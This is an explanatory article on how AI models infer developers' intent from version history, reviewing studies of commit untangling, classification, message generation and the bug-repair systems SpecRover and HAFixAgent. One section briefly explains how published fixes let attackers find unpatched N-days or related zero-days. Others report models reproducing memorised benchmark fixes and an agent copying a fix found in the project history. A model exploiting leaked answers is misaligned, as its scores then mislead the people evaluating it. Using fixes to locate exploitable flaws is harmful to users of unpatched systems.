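# Inferring Developer Intent from Version History: How AI Models Do It and Who It Serves

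## What a version history records and what it means to infer intent from it

Version control is software that keeps the past states of a set of files and records who changed them, when and, if that person explained the change, why. Most programming teams use it, and the most common system is Git. A newcomer to a project can use its version history to see changes that the authors tried, took back or left half done, which the finished code does not show. AI models that read and write code can also use this record for intent inference, which means working out what an author meant a change to achieve from the change and the record around it.

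A project's maintainers infer developers' intent to fix a bug the way those developers would have wanted, or to find other places where the same bug remains. Attackers can use the same public history to infer from a published fix where the flaw is. How useful this inference is to either group depends partly on how much intent the history records.

### The parts of the record

Developers record each change to the code as a commit, with an author, a date and a message. According to Git's glossary, the system stores the resulting state of the files rather than the change itself. Each commit points to a snapshot of the files and to the commit or commits before it. Comparing two snapshots produces the diff, which lists the lines that a commit removed and added. The diff shows exactly what text changed, but not why. Git doesn't record file renames either, and identifies likely ones afterwards by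 comparing snapshots.

If a version history records the reason for a change, it does so in the commit message. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer's intent exists only in the developer's mind until someone writes it down. The researchers read 1,597 messages from five Java projects and found that about 56% gave both a summary of the change and a reason for it, while another 28% gave only the summary. These figures probably overstate how often programmers in general explain their changes, since the researchers chose popular and active projects, accepted a bare link to a bug report as a reason, and did not require a reason for trivial changes such as spelling corrections. They also excluded 52 commits that each made more than one change. The message for a tangled commit like these has to cover several purposes, and often covers only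 one.

Git's blame function shows which commit last changed each line of a file. In an example from the Git handbook, blame traces fourteen consecutive lines of a Linux kernel build file to commits that three people made between 2005 and 2014. Someone puzzled by one of those lines can look up who last changed it and read the commit message. But blame covers only lines still in the file, and an older edition of the Git manual warns that it reveals nothing about lines that someone has deleted or replaced.

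A revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one, and both stay in the record. It strongly suggests that its author decided the project was better off without the earlier change, but the reason is often unclear. Git fills in a basic message that identifies the undone commit. The Git manual strongly recommends adding the reason, but an author in a hurry can leave the message as it is.

A partial fix removes only some of the instances or causes of a fault. It can show where the author stopped looking. Authors seldom label a fix as partial because they seldom know it is, so a reader has to infer it from a later commit that completes the fix or from an idea of what the code should do.

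Even the author's name on a commit now needs to be read with some care, because an AI tool may have written the code. In that case, the person named may have intended only what they asked the tool for. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) collected 35,361 comments in public code that mention the use of an AI tool (*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*).

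### Four things a model may recover

Take an invented booking program with a function that turns text such as "2024-03-09" into a date. When a customer leaves the field blank, the program crashes. In March a developer commits this change, with the message "Fix crash on blank date" (the plus signs mark added lines):

```diff
 def parse_date(text):
+    if len(text) != 10:
+        return None
     year, month, day = text.split("-")
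     return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

Any text that is not exactly ten characters long now produces `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and the program carries on. In April the developer reverts the commit and keeps Git's automatic message. A commit in May, with the message "Handle blank date", adds a narrower check that returns `None` only if the text is empty.

**What changed** is the easiest thing to recover. A check was added, removed, and then added back in a narrower form. A program can compute this without understanding dates, but it has to look at all three commits. Comparing February's code with May's shows one small addition, and blame attributes it to the May commit, with no trace of the check from March.

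**The immediate purpose** is what one change was meant to do. The March commit was meant to stop the crash, as its message states. The May commit's message gives only half of its purpose. The revert in April suggests that the ten-character check caused a problem, most likely by rejecting dates such as "2024-3-9", which is eight characters long and worked before March. So the May commit was probably meant to stop the crash without rejecting short dates. That full purpose isn't in any commit message, but a model could support the guess by finding a customer's complaint from April or a test that uses a short date.

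Much of the work on reading commits with AI aims at this level. *Atomizer* (2026), a system for separating tangled commits, has a model identify what changed, then how, then why, and finally produce a category and a one-line summary. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) used three models to judge the main purpose of each of 5,303 commits.

**The intended rule** is the condition that the author wanted the code to satisfy, in this place and others like it. At least two rules fit the history in this example. One possible rule is that any text that does not name a real day should produce `None`. In that case the May commit is a partial fix, since a customer who types "tomorrow" still crashes the program. (The March check did not enforce this rule either, because "next month" has ten characters.) Another possible rule is that a blank field is a legitimate way to leave the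 date open, but anything else malformed should cause an error so that somebody notices. In that case the May commit is a complete fix. The three commits do not show which rule the developer had in mind, and a model that picks the wrong one will change code that was right.

**The wider goal** is what the author or project wanted the software to be or do for people. The developer may have wanted customers to book without struggling with a form, or may have needed old files with short dates to keep loading. At this level, a model relies heavily on general information about booking programs. The history also mixes people's mistakes with their goals, which complicates any attempt to learn human goals from behaviour.

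Some experimental evidence suggests that purposes are harder to recover than changes. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took commits with accurate messages, had AI models falsify the messages in seven ways, and asked six openly available models to tell accurate from false. The six models spotted a wrong file, a wrong component or a wrong operation ("remove" for "add") more easily than a wrong purpose. On average they caught 86% of the false messages, but they also flagged more than a third of the accurate ones as false. Because AI models wrote the false messages, human errors might be easier or harder to catch.

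### What could count as the right answer

The author's message, the obvious reference for scoring a model's inference, is often a poor one. Messages can omit the reason for a change, careless authors can write messages that don't match the diff, and a few authors write false ones on purpose. A true message can also mislead. "Handle blank date" leaves out the short dates, so a model that worked out the fuller purpose could score worse than one that merely paraphrased the message.

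One could ask the author instead, but few reply. When Tian and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 958 experienced contributors, they got 30 usable replies. Those contributors agreed with the researchers' labels in 102 of 120 cases, but they only had to judge whether a message contained a "what" and a "why". Recalling the purpose of a change made three years ago is much harder, and people tend to fill the gaps with what they learned later. The author may also never have had a rule in mind. The developer of the booking program, for example, might not have thought about "tomorrow".

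Tests have the advantage that a computer can run them. A test is a small program that feeds the code an input and compares the result with what the test's writer expected. Developers often add one along with a fix, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses such tests to measure intent. Its clearest case concerns `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. A faulty type check could make it crash. One possible patch leaves that check alone and, just before the step that crashes, raises an error if either endpoint is not text. It therefore rejects a number paired with a numeral in text form, which PHP is meant to allow. The developers' own patch corrects the faulty check and still accepts such pairs. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the older tests, but only the developers'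 patch passes the test that came with the fix.

This is not a rare accident. Le and colleagues gave 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects to three generations of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Model | Patches that stop the crash | Patches that pass the developers' test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
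| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

With the newest of the three, about a third of the patches that look successful do something other than what the developers' test requires. Some of these may not be failures of intent inference, because tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks built from real bug reports and their fixes. The auditors picked tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and found material flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test requires a new function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a programmer could do everything the project wanted and still fail. Le and colleagues confirmed that the original fix passes each of their tests,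 but those tests could still be too strict in this way.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken, some because incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI explains the over-strict tests by saying that developers write tests to validate one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. That explanation applies to any use of tests as evidence of intent.

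Later commits are the remaining candidate, since reverting or extending a change is evidence that it fell short. But developers also change their minds, and then a later commit reflects a new intent and is little evidence of the old one. Undoing a change doesn't always mean regretting it, either. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) follows AI agents, models that run commands and edit files by themselves, through repair sessions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly fixed a bug in an astronomy library, undid the fix to see how the code behaved without it, discovered a second, unrelated bug, and ended up fixing both. Gemini 3 Flash, working on the web framework Django, also undid a correct fix, but replaced it with a more complicated condition and failed. These were steps within a working session, not published commits, but someone who saw only the undoing could not have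 told that Gemini 3.1 Pro was running an experiment and Gemini 3 Flash was making a mistake.

### Other explanations of a model's success

Suppose a model correctly reports that the booking program must not crash on blank dates and must accept short dates. It may have inferred this from the revert, or it may have reached the answer in a much simpler way.

The model could have recognised a common pattern. Checks for empty input are very common in programming, and a model could guess the purpose of this one without seeing any history. *RepoReasoner* (2026) offers evidence that familiarity matters. It tested how well models predict the output of code, and every model did worse when the code was rewritten with the same logic. The paper attributes the drop to memorised material, though a preference for familiar forms would have the same effect.

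The model could have remembered the project, since models train on public code. To check for this, OpenAI had one model question three others about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its position in the file. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that some answers to questions about whole projects nearly repeated accepted replies on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers told models to ignore prior knowledge, although that instruction might also hurt performance for other reasons. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more careful procedure, in which experts reveal a bug report piece by piece before the model sees any code,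 and watch for details that nobody has given it yet.

Alternatively, the model could have found the fix in the project's history. Test set-ups often contain that history, and sometimes it includes the later commit that fixed the bug. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found this problem in a set of 300 tasks and removed the later commits. None of the eight models tested scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 percentage points.

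*FrogNano* (2026) treats an agent's lookup of a commit as legitimate if the commit is older than the version the agent has to repair. Le and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. The task description mentioned that a bug was the return of an old one, so the agent searched the history for the old bug's number, found the earlier fix and copied it almost line for line. The *FrogNano* rule would allow this, but Le and colleagues class it as leakage, while granting that a human developer would have done the same. Both views are reasonable. Either way, the case is weak evidence that the agent inferred intent, because it could use the history well without knowing why the earlier fix took the form it did.

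One way to separate these explanations is to change the history but not the final code. If the model gives the same account of the booking program without the revert, the revert contributed nothing. If the complaint in the April revert is changed to one about another kind of date, and the model's account changes to match, the model is using the history. A maintainer with one bug to fix may not care which explanation holds, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will do on other projects. Memory doesn't help with a private project, and common patterns are a poor guide to a project with unusual requirements.

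### Vulnerabilities and dual use

A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone make software do what its owners forbid, such as reveal private data. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day is publicly known or fixed but still present on systems that lack the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users, who may install updates late or never. Variant analysis means searching for unfixed flaws that resemble one already fixed. It relies more on the intended rule than on the diff, because a related flaw can break the same rule in code that looks quite different.

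Intent inference is dual use because the same skill, applied to the same public record, helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. The March commit in the booking program gives a maintainer reason to check whether a blank time also causes a crash, but it also shows everyone else that copies without the update crash on a blank date. That is a nuisance in a booking form, but when the fault is a vulnerability, the published fix points an attacker to an N-day that stays usable on each system until it is updated. If the fix was partial, or if the same mistake remains unnoticed in another function, an attacker who works out the intended rule before the maintainers do may find a zero-day.

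## Telling why a change was made: tests on commits and reverts

The most direct tests of intent inference give a model a commit and score how well it identifies the commit's purpose. Depending on the test, the model separates changes that serve different purposes, picks a category such as "bug fix", or writes the commit message. Each test needs an answer key, and what a score means depends heavily on where that key came from.

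### Tangled commits

A tangled commit mixes changes made for unrelated purposes. Developers make them because they are short of time or because the boundary between two jobs isn't clear while they work, according to *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Someone fixing a bug may also tidy the surrounding code and correct the documentation in the same commit. Hou and colleagues read 734 randomly chosen commits from two C# projects and judged 32% of them tangled in one project and 36% in the other. Earlier estimates range from 11% to 40%.

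Tangling makes a history harder to use. If one commit adds a feature and also fixes a vulnerability, reverting the commit to remove the feature brings the vulnerability back. A reader who assumes each commit has one purpose will also mistake unrelated lines for part of the fix.

Older programs for separating tangled commits follow structural links between the changed lines, such as one line using a variable that another line sets. This can group unrelated edits and separate related ones. *Atomizer* gives an example from shadow-maint, a set of tools for managing user accounts. One edit changes the type of a variable to stop a compiler warning, and another corrects a wrong function name. A structural method groups them because both involve the same variable, although they are otherwise unrelated. In a commit to the search engine Elasticsearch, three edits to a test create an index, query it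 and delete it. They are plainly one job, but a structural method separates them because no variable connects them. Hou and colleagues found related changes without a structural link in 71% of the commits they sampled from one project and 62% of those from the other.

### From what to how to why

*Atomizer* first splits the commit into small pieces, each containing changed statements that depend on each other and the few unchanged lines needed to understand them. For each piece, a model describes what changed in the text, then how that affects the program's behaviour, then why the developer needed it. The model must assign the reason to one of seven categories: bug fix, feature, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), performance, documentation, test or other. It then writes a one-line summary.

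The steps would go roughly like this for the March commit in the booking program. The developer added a check on the length of the text, so text of the wrong length now produces `None` instead of reaching the step that crashed. The category is "bug fix", and the summary might be "Prevent crash on malformed dates".

The system then groups the pieces one at a time, comparing each with the existing groups in the same category. It adds the piece to the group whose purpose fits, or starts a new group if none does. After each addition, it rewrites the group's purpose to cover the new piece. An early mistake could affect all the later groupings, so the same model reviews each finished group. It keeps the largest set of pieces that one purpose can explain and sends the others back for regrouping, for up to three rounds. This might help with the two shadow-maint edits. Both are fixes, so the first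 pass could easily group them together, but the review should find that they don't share a purpose.

### What the untangling scores measure

Researchers create artificial tangled commits by merging a few commits that each seem to have a single purpose, so they know which original commit each line came from. The main score is the share of changed statements that a system puts in the right group. On a widely used set of 1,612 artificial C# commits, *Atomizer* running on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.0%, against 50.5% for the best structural method. Its lead was about 6 points on the smallest commits and 16 on the largest. On a small set of real commits labelled by expert developers, it scored 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java.

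Reasoning from what to how to why seems to matter within this system. When the researchers removed that sequence and had the model summarise the intent of each piece directly, the score fell to 49.8%, slightly below the structural method. However, Hou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on its own on the same C# dataset, with one plain instruction, and it scored 60%, while *Atomizer* running on DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.4%. The two teams may have prepared the code differently, so I would not read much into a gap of a few points. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute much of *Atomizer*'s result to the reasoning sequence.

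Hou and colleagues' own system, ColaUntangle, uses one model to look for structural links, another to look for shared meaning, and a third to reconcile their answers. It scored 72% on the C# set and 69% on a larger Java set. To check for memorised answers, the researchers built 300 new tangles from commits made after DeepSeek-V3's release. The scores fell only slightly, to 70% and 66%.

None of these scores measures whether a model's stated reason for a change is correct. A system can get credit for separating the two shadow-maint edits and still be wrong about why the developer wanted either of them, because the answer key records only where each line came from.

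The answer key is also unreliable. Hou and colleagues examined 50 of ColaUntangle's errors. In 17 of them, the original commit was supposed to have a single purpose but already contained unrelated changes, so the system lost marks for separating them. In another five, the system joined two original commits that arguably belonged together. In one pair, the first commit removed a statement and the second put it back inside a condition. Someone reading that history for intent would want to see the two commits as parts of one effort, like the March and May commits in the booking program, which are two attempts at one fix.

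A developer can disagree with a split that scores perfectly. ColaUntangle split one commit into a bug fix, a version number change and the tests for the fix, matching the answer key exactly. One of the four experienced developers who rated its explanations marked this one down because fixing a bug and testing the fix felt like a single task. Hou and colleagues conclude that where one purpose ends and another begins is subjective. *Atomizer* would probably make the same split, since it compares a piece only with groups in the same category, and "bug fix" and "test" are different categories.

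### Sorting commits into categories

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tests the labelling of a change's category on its own. The researchers wanted to know whether people modify code from AI agents for different reasons than code written by humans. Three openly available models labelled each of the 5,303 modifying commits as corrective (fixing a defect), perfective (improving what exists), adaptive (adding functions or meeting new requirements) or preventive (avoiding future problems). One researcher labelled 618 of the commits by hand without seeing the models' answers, and a second person labelled 100 of those.

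The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of commits that two labellers put in the same category and c is the share expected to match by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Labellers compared | κ |
|---|---|
| The two people | 0.68 |
| Each model and the first person | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Each model, shown only the commit message, and the first person | 0.68 to 0.74 |
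| Keyword rules and the first person | 0.38 |
| The three models with one another (a version of κ for several labellers) | 0.84 |

On this task the models do about as well as a second person. They also make many of the same mistakes, since they agree with one another more than with the human labels, and a vote among them was hardly better than the best single model. Disagreement among them is still a useful warning, because the majority choice matched the human label only 54% of the time when one model chose a different category, compared with 86% when all three agreed.

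The most important result for intent inference is in the row for messages alone, where the models did as well without the diff as with it. For most commits, then, they were probably translating the author's stated purpose into a category. That is useful, but it doesn't require inferring the purpose, and it helps little when a message like "Handle blank date" omits half of it.

Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026), in *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, had three models classify commits from the diff instead. The 3,200 commits came from the database InfluxDB, whose developers had begun each message with a standard label such as "fix" or "docs". The models chose among six labels, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The best result was 61.5%, from Mistral-7B with a few worked examples in its instructions, compared with 33.6%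 for the same model without examples. All three models did worse with step-by-step reasoning than with examples.

The commits all come from one project, and these models are small and old by current standards, so stronger models might do much better. The labels also depend partly on convention. Al Hasan and colleagues told the models that "feature" takes precedence over "fix" when both apply, so a commit that adds a feature to cure a bug should be labeled "feature" even if the developer mainly wanted to fix the bug.

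Labelling errors can change a study's conclusions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, one of the 5,303 commit messages begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style". The keyword rules label the commit a defect repair because of the word "fix", while two of the three models label it an improvement. Under the keyword rules, people seemed to modify code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, for different reasons than they modify human-written code. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared under every model's labels.

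The researchers also re-ran a design by Xia and Miller, who had reported that agent code needs more bug fixes than human code. Agent code looked about a third less likely than human code to need a fix at any given time when the labels were based mainly on keywords, but about a third more likely when the labels came from the models. Neither difference was statistically significant, but either result alone could easily mislead a reader. After correction for the models' errors, roughly one modification in four fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

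Categories like these only roughly describe a commit's immediate purpose. The March and May commits in the booking program are both fixes. A model could label every commit in that project correctly and still fail to determine whether the program should crash when a customer types "tomorrow".

### Writing the reason down

A generated commit message could in principle convey much more than a category. Early tools analysed the code and listed what had changed and where, but they often missed the developer's intent (Kuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Brevity is the Soul of Wit*). Later systems learned from pairs of diffs and human-written messages. Kuang and colleagues give their model a short summary of the change along with the code's comments and its method and class names, because developers put some of their intent into comments and names. If the function in the booking program had been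 called `parse_optional_date`, a reader would have learned more about blank dates from the name than from any of the three diffs.

Researchers usually score a generated message by its similarity to the one the developer wrote. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can miss whether the message explains the change. A developer on the Apache Isis project updated the Javassist code library and wrote "Bumping version of javassist to latest." A model's message gave the old and new version numbers. It scored 27 out of 100 for shared wording and 86 for similar meaning, which Zhou and colleagues consider favourable. Neither message mentions the reason for the update. According to a bug report, the program kept creating new objects through Javassist until it ran out of memory. When an existing search method used the generated message to look for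 the commit that fixed this bug, it ranked the right commit 249th.

Similarity scores also reward systems for imitating poor messages. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), an older system, COME, had high similarity scores on an established dataset, but human raters preferred the messages of the best language models. The researchers attribute this to the low quality of the dataset's original messages. They also found that ratings by a language model tracked human ratings much more closely than similarity scores did.

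However, a model cannot be relied on to judge the reason given for a change. Zhang and colleagues tested this with deliberately falsified commit messages. In one case they describe, a commit removed a debugging aid from the database Apache Doris. The false message claimed that this made a count of written bytes more accurate, when in fact the debugging aid could cause a bug. The model worked through the diff step by step and accepted the false reason. None of the three methods the researchers tried for improving its judgement helped. The underlying difficulty is that many different reasons can lead to the same edit, so a false reason can fit the diff well enough, as it did here.

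Zhou and colleagues accept that a model can't fully recover intent from the diff alone. Their system, TraceMsg, first writes a provisional reason from the diff, then revises it using a report of a bug the commit may have fixed. It ranked the right commit first in about 89% of searches across six projects. But it can give the same commit different reasons for different bug reports, which is fine for finding a match but makes those reasons weak evidence of what the developer had in mind.

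The reason for a change is often recorded somewhere other than the commit message. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasoning behind 63 commits in five Java projects. The commit messages mostly gave the goal of the change. Bug reports and pull requests, where developers propose and discuss changes, more often gave the need for it and the alternatives considered. For example, one commit message in the networking library OkHttp reads "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN lets two computers agree on a protocol. A code comment and two bug reports explain that a fault in Android 4.4 could crash programs that used ALPN, and one of the reports lists workarounds the developers considered.

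Sun and colleagues built Argus, a system that collects and summarises such sentences. On 50 test commits it found 93% of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it picked were relevant. Twelve programmers who tried the summaries found them useful. For a maintainer, finding a recorded reason is usually better than inferring one. Records of rejected alternatives are especially valuable because they can show which conditions the developers were unwilling to accept.

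### Reverts as evidence

A reverted change is also an alternative that the project tried and rejected. Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits Being Reverted?*, studied four open-source and two industrial projects and found that 1% to 5% of commits were later reverted. They say one can often guess at the purpose of a revert, for example to undo a change that broke the build.

How often a commit message clearly states the reason for a change depends on the project's customs. *ReDef* (2025), a dataset for training models to predict defects, started with 6,257 commits that developers had later reverted and aimed to keep only those where the revert was clearly a response to a bug. It discarded about half, mostly because the stated reason for the revert was not specific enough. This suggests that missing or vague reasons are common, but the figure can't be applied to all reverts,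 because *ReDef* required a particular kind of reason and had already filtered the commits in other ways.

The Linux kernel is stricter about reverts. According to *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a developer who wants to undo a change that has reached the main version must submit another patch explaining why the revert is needed, so a revert there probably has a strong justification.

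Sometimes the explanation is in a neighbouring commit. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) describes two consecutive commits in zuul, a program that routes web traffic. The first reverts a change to a component called `FilterProcessor` and has only Git's automatic message. The second undoes part of the preceding commit, and its message explains that abandoning a single shared copy of the component "impacted too many filters that depended on getting access to it". From the first message alone, a model could infer only that somebody had changed their mind. With both, it could infer that other parts of the program need access to that shared copy, which is close to an intended rule and would matter to anyone editing the component later.

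Nobody seems to have published a test that has models explain why developers reverted a commit and then checks the answers. This gap is significant because the tests on tangled commits, categories and messages cover little beyond a commit's immediate purpose. None of them checks whether a model can identify the other inputs or places in the code that the author's intention covers.

Researchers could test models against the explanations kernel developers gave for their reverts. They would show a model the original patch, the revert and the surrounding code, but hide the developer's explanation, then compare it with the model's. They would need recent reverts, so that the model could not have memorised the explanations. In a harder version, the model would predict what the replacement must do differently, and researchers would check the prediction using the tests that came with the real replacement.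 In the booking program, a model would pass if it worked out from the March commit and the April revert that the next attempt had to accept "2024-3-9".

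## Repairing bugs: SpecRover and HAFixAgent

A program that repairs bugs has to act on some idea of what the developer wanted, and if that idea is wrong, the mistake ends up in the code. For years, that idea came mainly from the project's tests. SpecRover (2024) has a language model describe how the faulty code should behave before another step attempts a fix. HAFixAgent (2025) also gives the model a past commit to learn from.

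### Why passing the tests is not enough

In the traditional version of the repair problem, a program fails at least one of a set of tests, and the task is to find a small change that makes them all pass. Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2024) point out in *SpecRover* that the tests then serve as an incomplete specification. Each test gives the right answer for one input and leaves the others open.

Suppose the booking program has two tests. One checks that "2024-03-09" produces the right date, and the other checks that a blank field produces `None`. The March and May commits both pass these tests, although the March commit rejects "2024-3-9". The tests alone therefore give a repair program no basis for choosing the May version. Researchers call a patch "overfitting" if it passes the tests but is incorrect.

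Often there is no test for the bug. When a user reports a fault, the project's own tests usually pass already, or the developers would have noticed the fault themselves. The bug report describes how the whole program should behave for its user, but the repair has to change one particular function, and usually nobody has written down what that function should do.

Stronger models don't remove the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and had to repair or discard 480. In one task, developers had added a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests covered only what happens when the cache fails, so a patch whose cache never stores or returns anything would pass.

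On the 642 tasks that remain, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passes the tests 99.4% of the time, but passing the tests doesn't show that a maintainer would want the patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had maintainers review test-passing patches from somewhat older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, alongside the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many of the models' patches. Maintainer approval is a stricter standard than matching the developer's intent, since a maintainer can also reject a patch for its style.

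### SpecRover: writing the specification first

SpecRover takes a bug report and the project's code, and divides the work among several agents. One writes a test that reproduces the reported bug. Another searches the code and, for each function it reads, writes a short statement of how that function should behave to fix the bug. A third uses the suspect functions and these statements to write a patch.

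A reviewer agent then runs the new test on the program before and after the patch. It decides separately whether the patch and the test are correct, and gives its reasons. If it rejects either one, the reasons go back to the agent that wrote it. An approved patch must still pass the project's existing tests. A correct fix sometimes has to break an old test, so if no patch passes after several attempts, another agent rereads the bug report and chooses among the candidates.

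Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that a function for comparing two groupings crashed when the group labels were letters, although it had worked in an earlier version. SpecRover traced the crash to `check_array`, a function that checks input data and tries to turn some of it into numbers. According to SpecRover, `check_array` was intended to skip this conversion when the data contains text that isn't a number.

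The function attempted the conversion in two places, and the first patch fixed only one of them. The reviewer agent ran the test, got the same error and explained that the patched function still tried to convert the data further down. The second patch fixed both places. The inferred specification was right from the start, but without the reviewer, SpecRover would have offered a patch that only partly met it.

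The reviewer can also approve a good patch that fails a bad test. For a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, the generated test compared an object with a piece of text, so it would have failed whatever the patch did. The reviewer rejected the test and approved the correct patch.

SpecRover resolved 31% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 19% of the 2,294 in the full SWE-bench benchmark. That was the best result among open-source systems at the time, though current models do far better. Two competitors that used the same main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 26% and 27% of the Lite tasks.

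A manual comparison found that only 56 of the 93 SpecRover patches that passed the benchmark's tests did the same thing as the developers' own fixes. Another 29 changed the right function in a different way, so SpecRover had identified where the developers would make the change but not exactly what they wanted it to do.

Ruan and colleagues also compared the inferred statements with the titles that developers gave their pull requests. In 72 of 101 cases the two expressed similar intent. But they made this comparison only where SpecRover had changed the same functions as the developers, and the inferred statements are likely to be most accurate in those cases. They didn't run the system without the statements, so it isn't clear how much the statements contributed to the repairs.

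The reviewer's approval is a fairly weak signal. In the 119 tasks with a generated test to run, the reviewer approved 52 patches, of which 26 (50%) were correct. Ruan and colleagues compared this 50% with the success rates of other systems, the best of which was 27%. A fairer baseline is SpecRover's own success rate on the same 119 tasks, which was 35% (42 correct patches). Approval therefore raised the chance that a patch was correct from about a third to a half, but the reviewer also rejected 16 correct patches.

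SpecRover can work from very little information. Given a crash report for a known vulnerability in the Linux kernel, it inferred that the function should check the sizes stated in an incoming message before copying any data, and it wrote a correct fix. However, a model could infer this from general knowledge, since any function that copies data from outside should make such a check. Projects also have their own rules, and a model needs evidence from the project to infer them. In the scikit-learn case, many programmers would check the version history after reading the user's remark that an earlier version had worked, but SpecRover doesn't use version history.

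### How HAFixAgent selects a commit

*HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether past commits help an agent repair bugs. The system uses Git's blame function to find the last commit that changed the faulty lines. It assumes that this commit probably introduced the bug, an idea taken from SZZ, a 2005 method named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. If so, the commit may show what the developer was trying to do and what went wrong. The assumption is often wrong. Someone may have reformatted the line since, or the mistake may be elsewhere in the program.

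In the main experiment, the faulty lines are the ones that the developers later changed or deleted in their fix. The agent is given the locations of these lines, whether or not it also gets history, but it is never given the fix. HAFixAgent runs blame on all the faulty lines. If they lead to several commits, a model picks the line most likely to be connected with the cause of the bug, and the system uses the commit behind that line.

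When a fix only adds lines, it changes no existing lines that HAFixAgent could run blame on. The system instead looks at the five lines before where the new code belongs and runs blame on the nearest one that does something, skipping comments and stray symbols. The reasoning is that developers tend to put new code next to related code. The March commit in the booking program only adds a check at the top of `parse_date`, so the system would look up who last changed the line above.

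The agent sees the selected commit in one of three forms:

- **Function names:** the names of all the functions in the files that the commit changed.
- **Before and after:** the full text of the faulty function before the commit and after it.
- **Diff:** the lines that the commit removed and added, across all its files.

HAFixAgent puts this material in the agent's instructions before the agent starts work. The agent can then search, edit and test the code, but HAFixAgent doesn't give it a tool for looking up more history.

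None of the three forms includes the commit message, where developers most often state their reasons, so the experiment tests only what a model can learn from old code. Shi and colleagues suggest adding commit messages and the discussions around bug reports in future work.

The booking program shows another drawback of relying on a single commit. Suppose a maintainer decides that "tomorrow" should no longer crash the program and rewrites the blank-field check. Blame on that check leads to the May commit, so the agent would not see the March attempt or the April revert, which contain the only hint that the program must accept short dates. The agent could easily bring back the ten-character check.

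### What the history added

The researchers used two collections of real bugs with their fixes: Defects4J, with 854 Java bugs, and BugsInPy, with 501 Python bugs. Blame found a commit for 71.1% of the Java bugs and 87.4% of the Python bugs. These shares measure how often the developers' fix changed or deleted an existing line. They don't show that the commit contains anything useful, because every existing line has a commit that last changed it. Among bugs with a line to blame, 99.5% of the Java bugs and 58.4% of the Python bugs led to a single commit.

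Shi and colleagues ran three models on every bug, once without history and once with each of the three forms of history. The table shows the number of bugs for which the agent's patch passed all the tests. The last column shows how many bugs the agent fixed in at least one of the three runs with history.

| Model and bugs | No history | Best single form of history | Gain | Any of the three forms |
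|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Java | 522 | 545 | 4.4% | 684 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Python | 373 | 377 | 1.1% | 463 |
| Devstral-Small-2, Java | 218 | 330 | 51.4% | 461 |
| Devstral-Small-2, Python | 160 | 217 | 35.6% | 324 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Java | 129 | 212 | 64.3% | 328 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Python | 91 | 120 | 31.9% | 192 |

DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, gained so little from any single form of history that the difference could be chance. The two weaker models gained a lot, which is unlikely to be chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can work out more from the current code alone, while a weaker one uses history to fill gaps in its understanding. All three are well behind today's best models, which would gain very little from history in this form if the trend continues.

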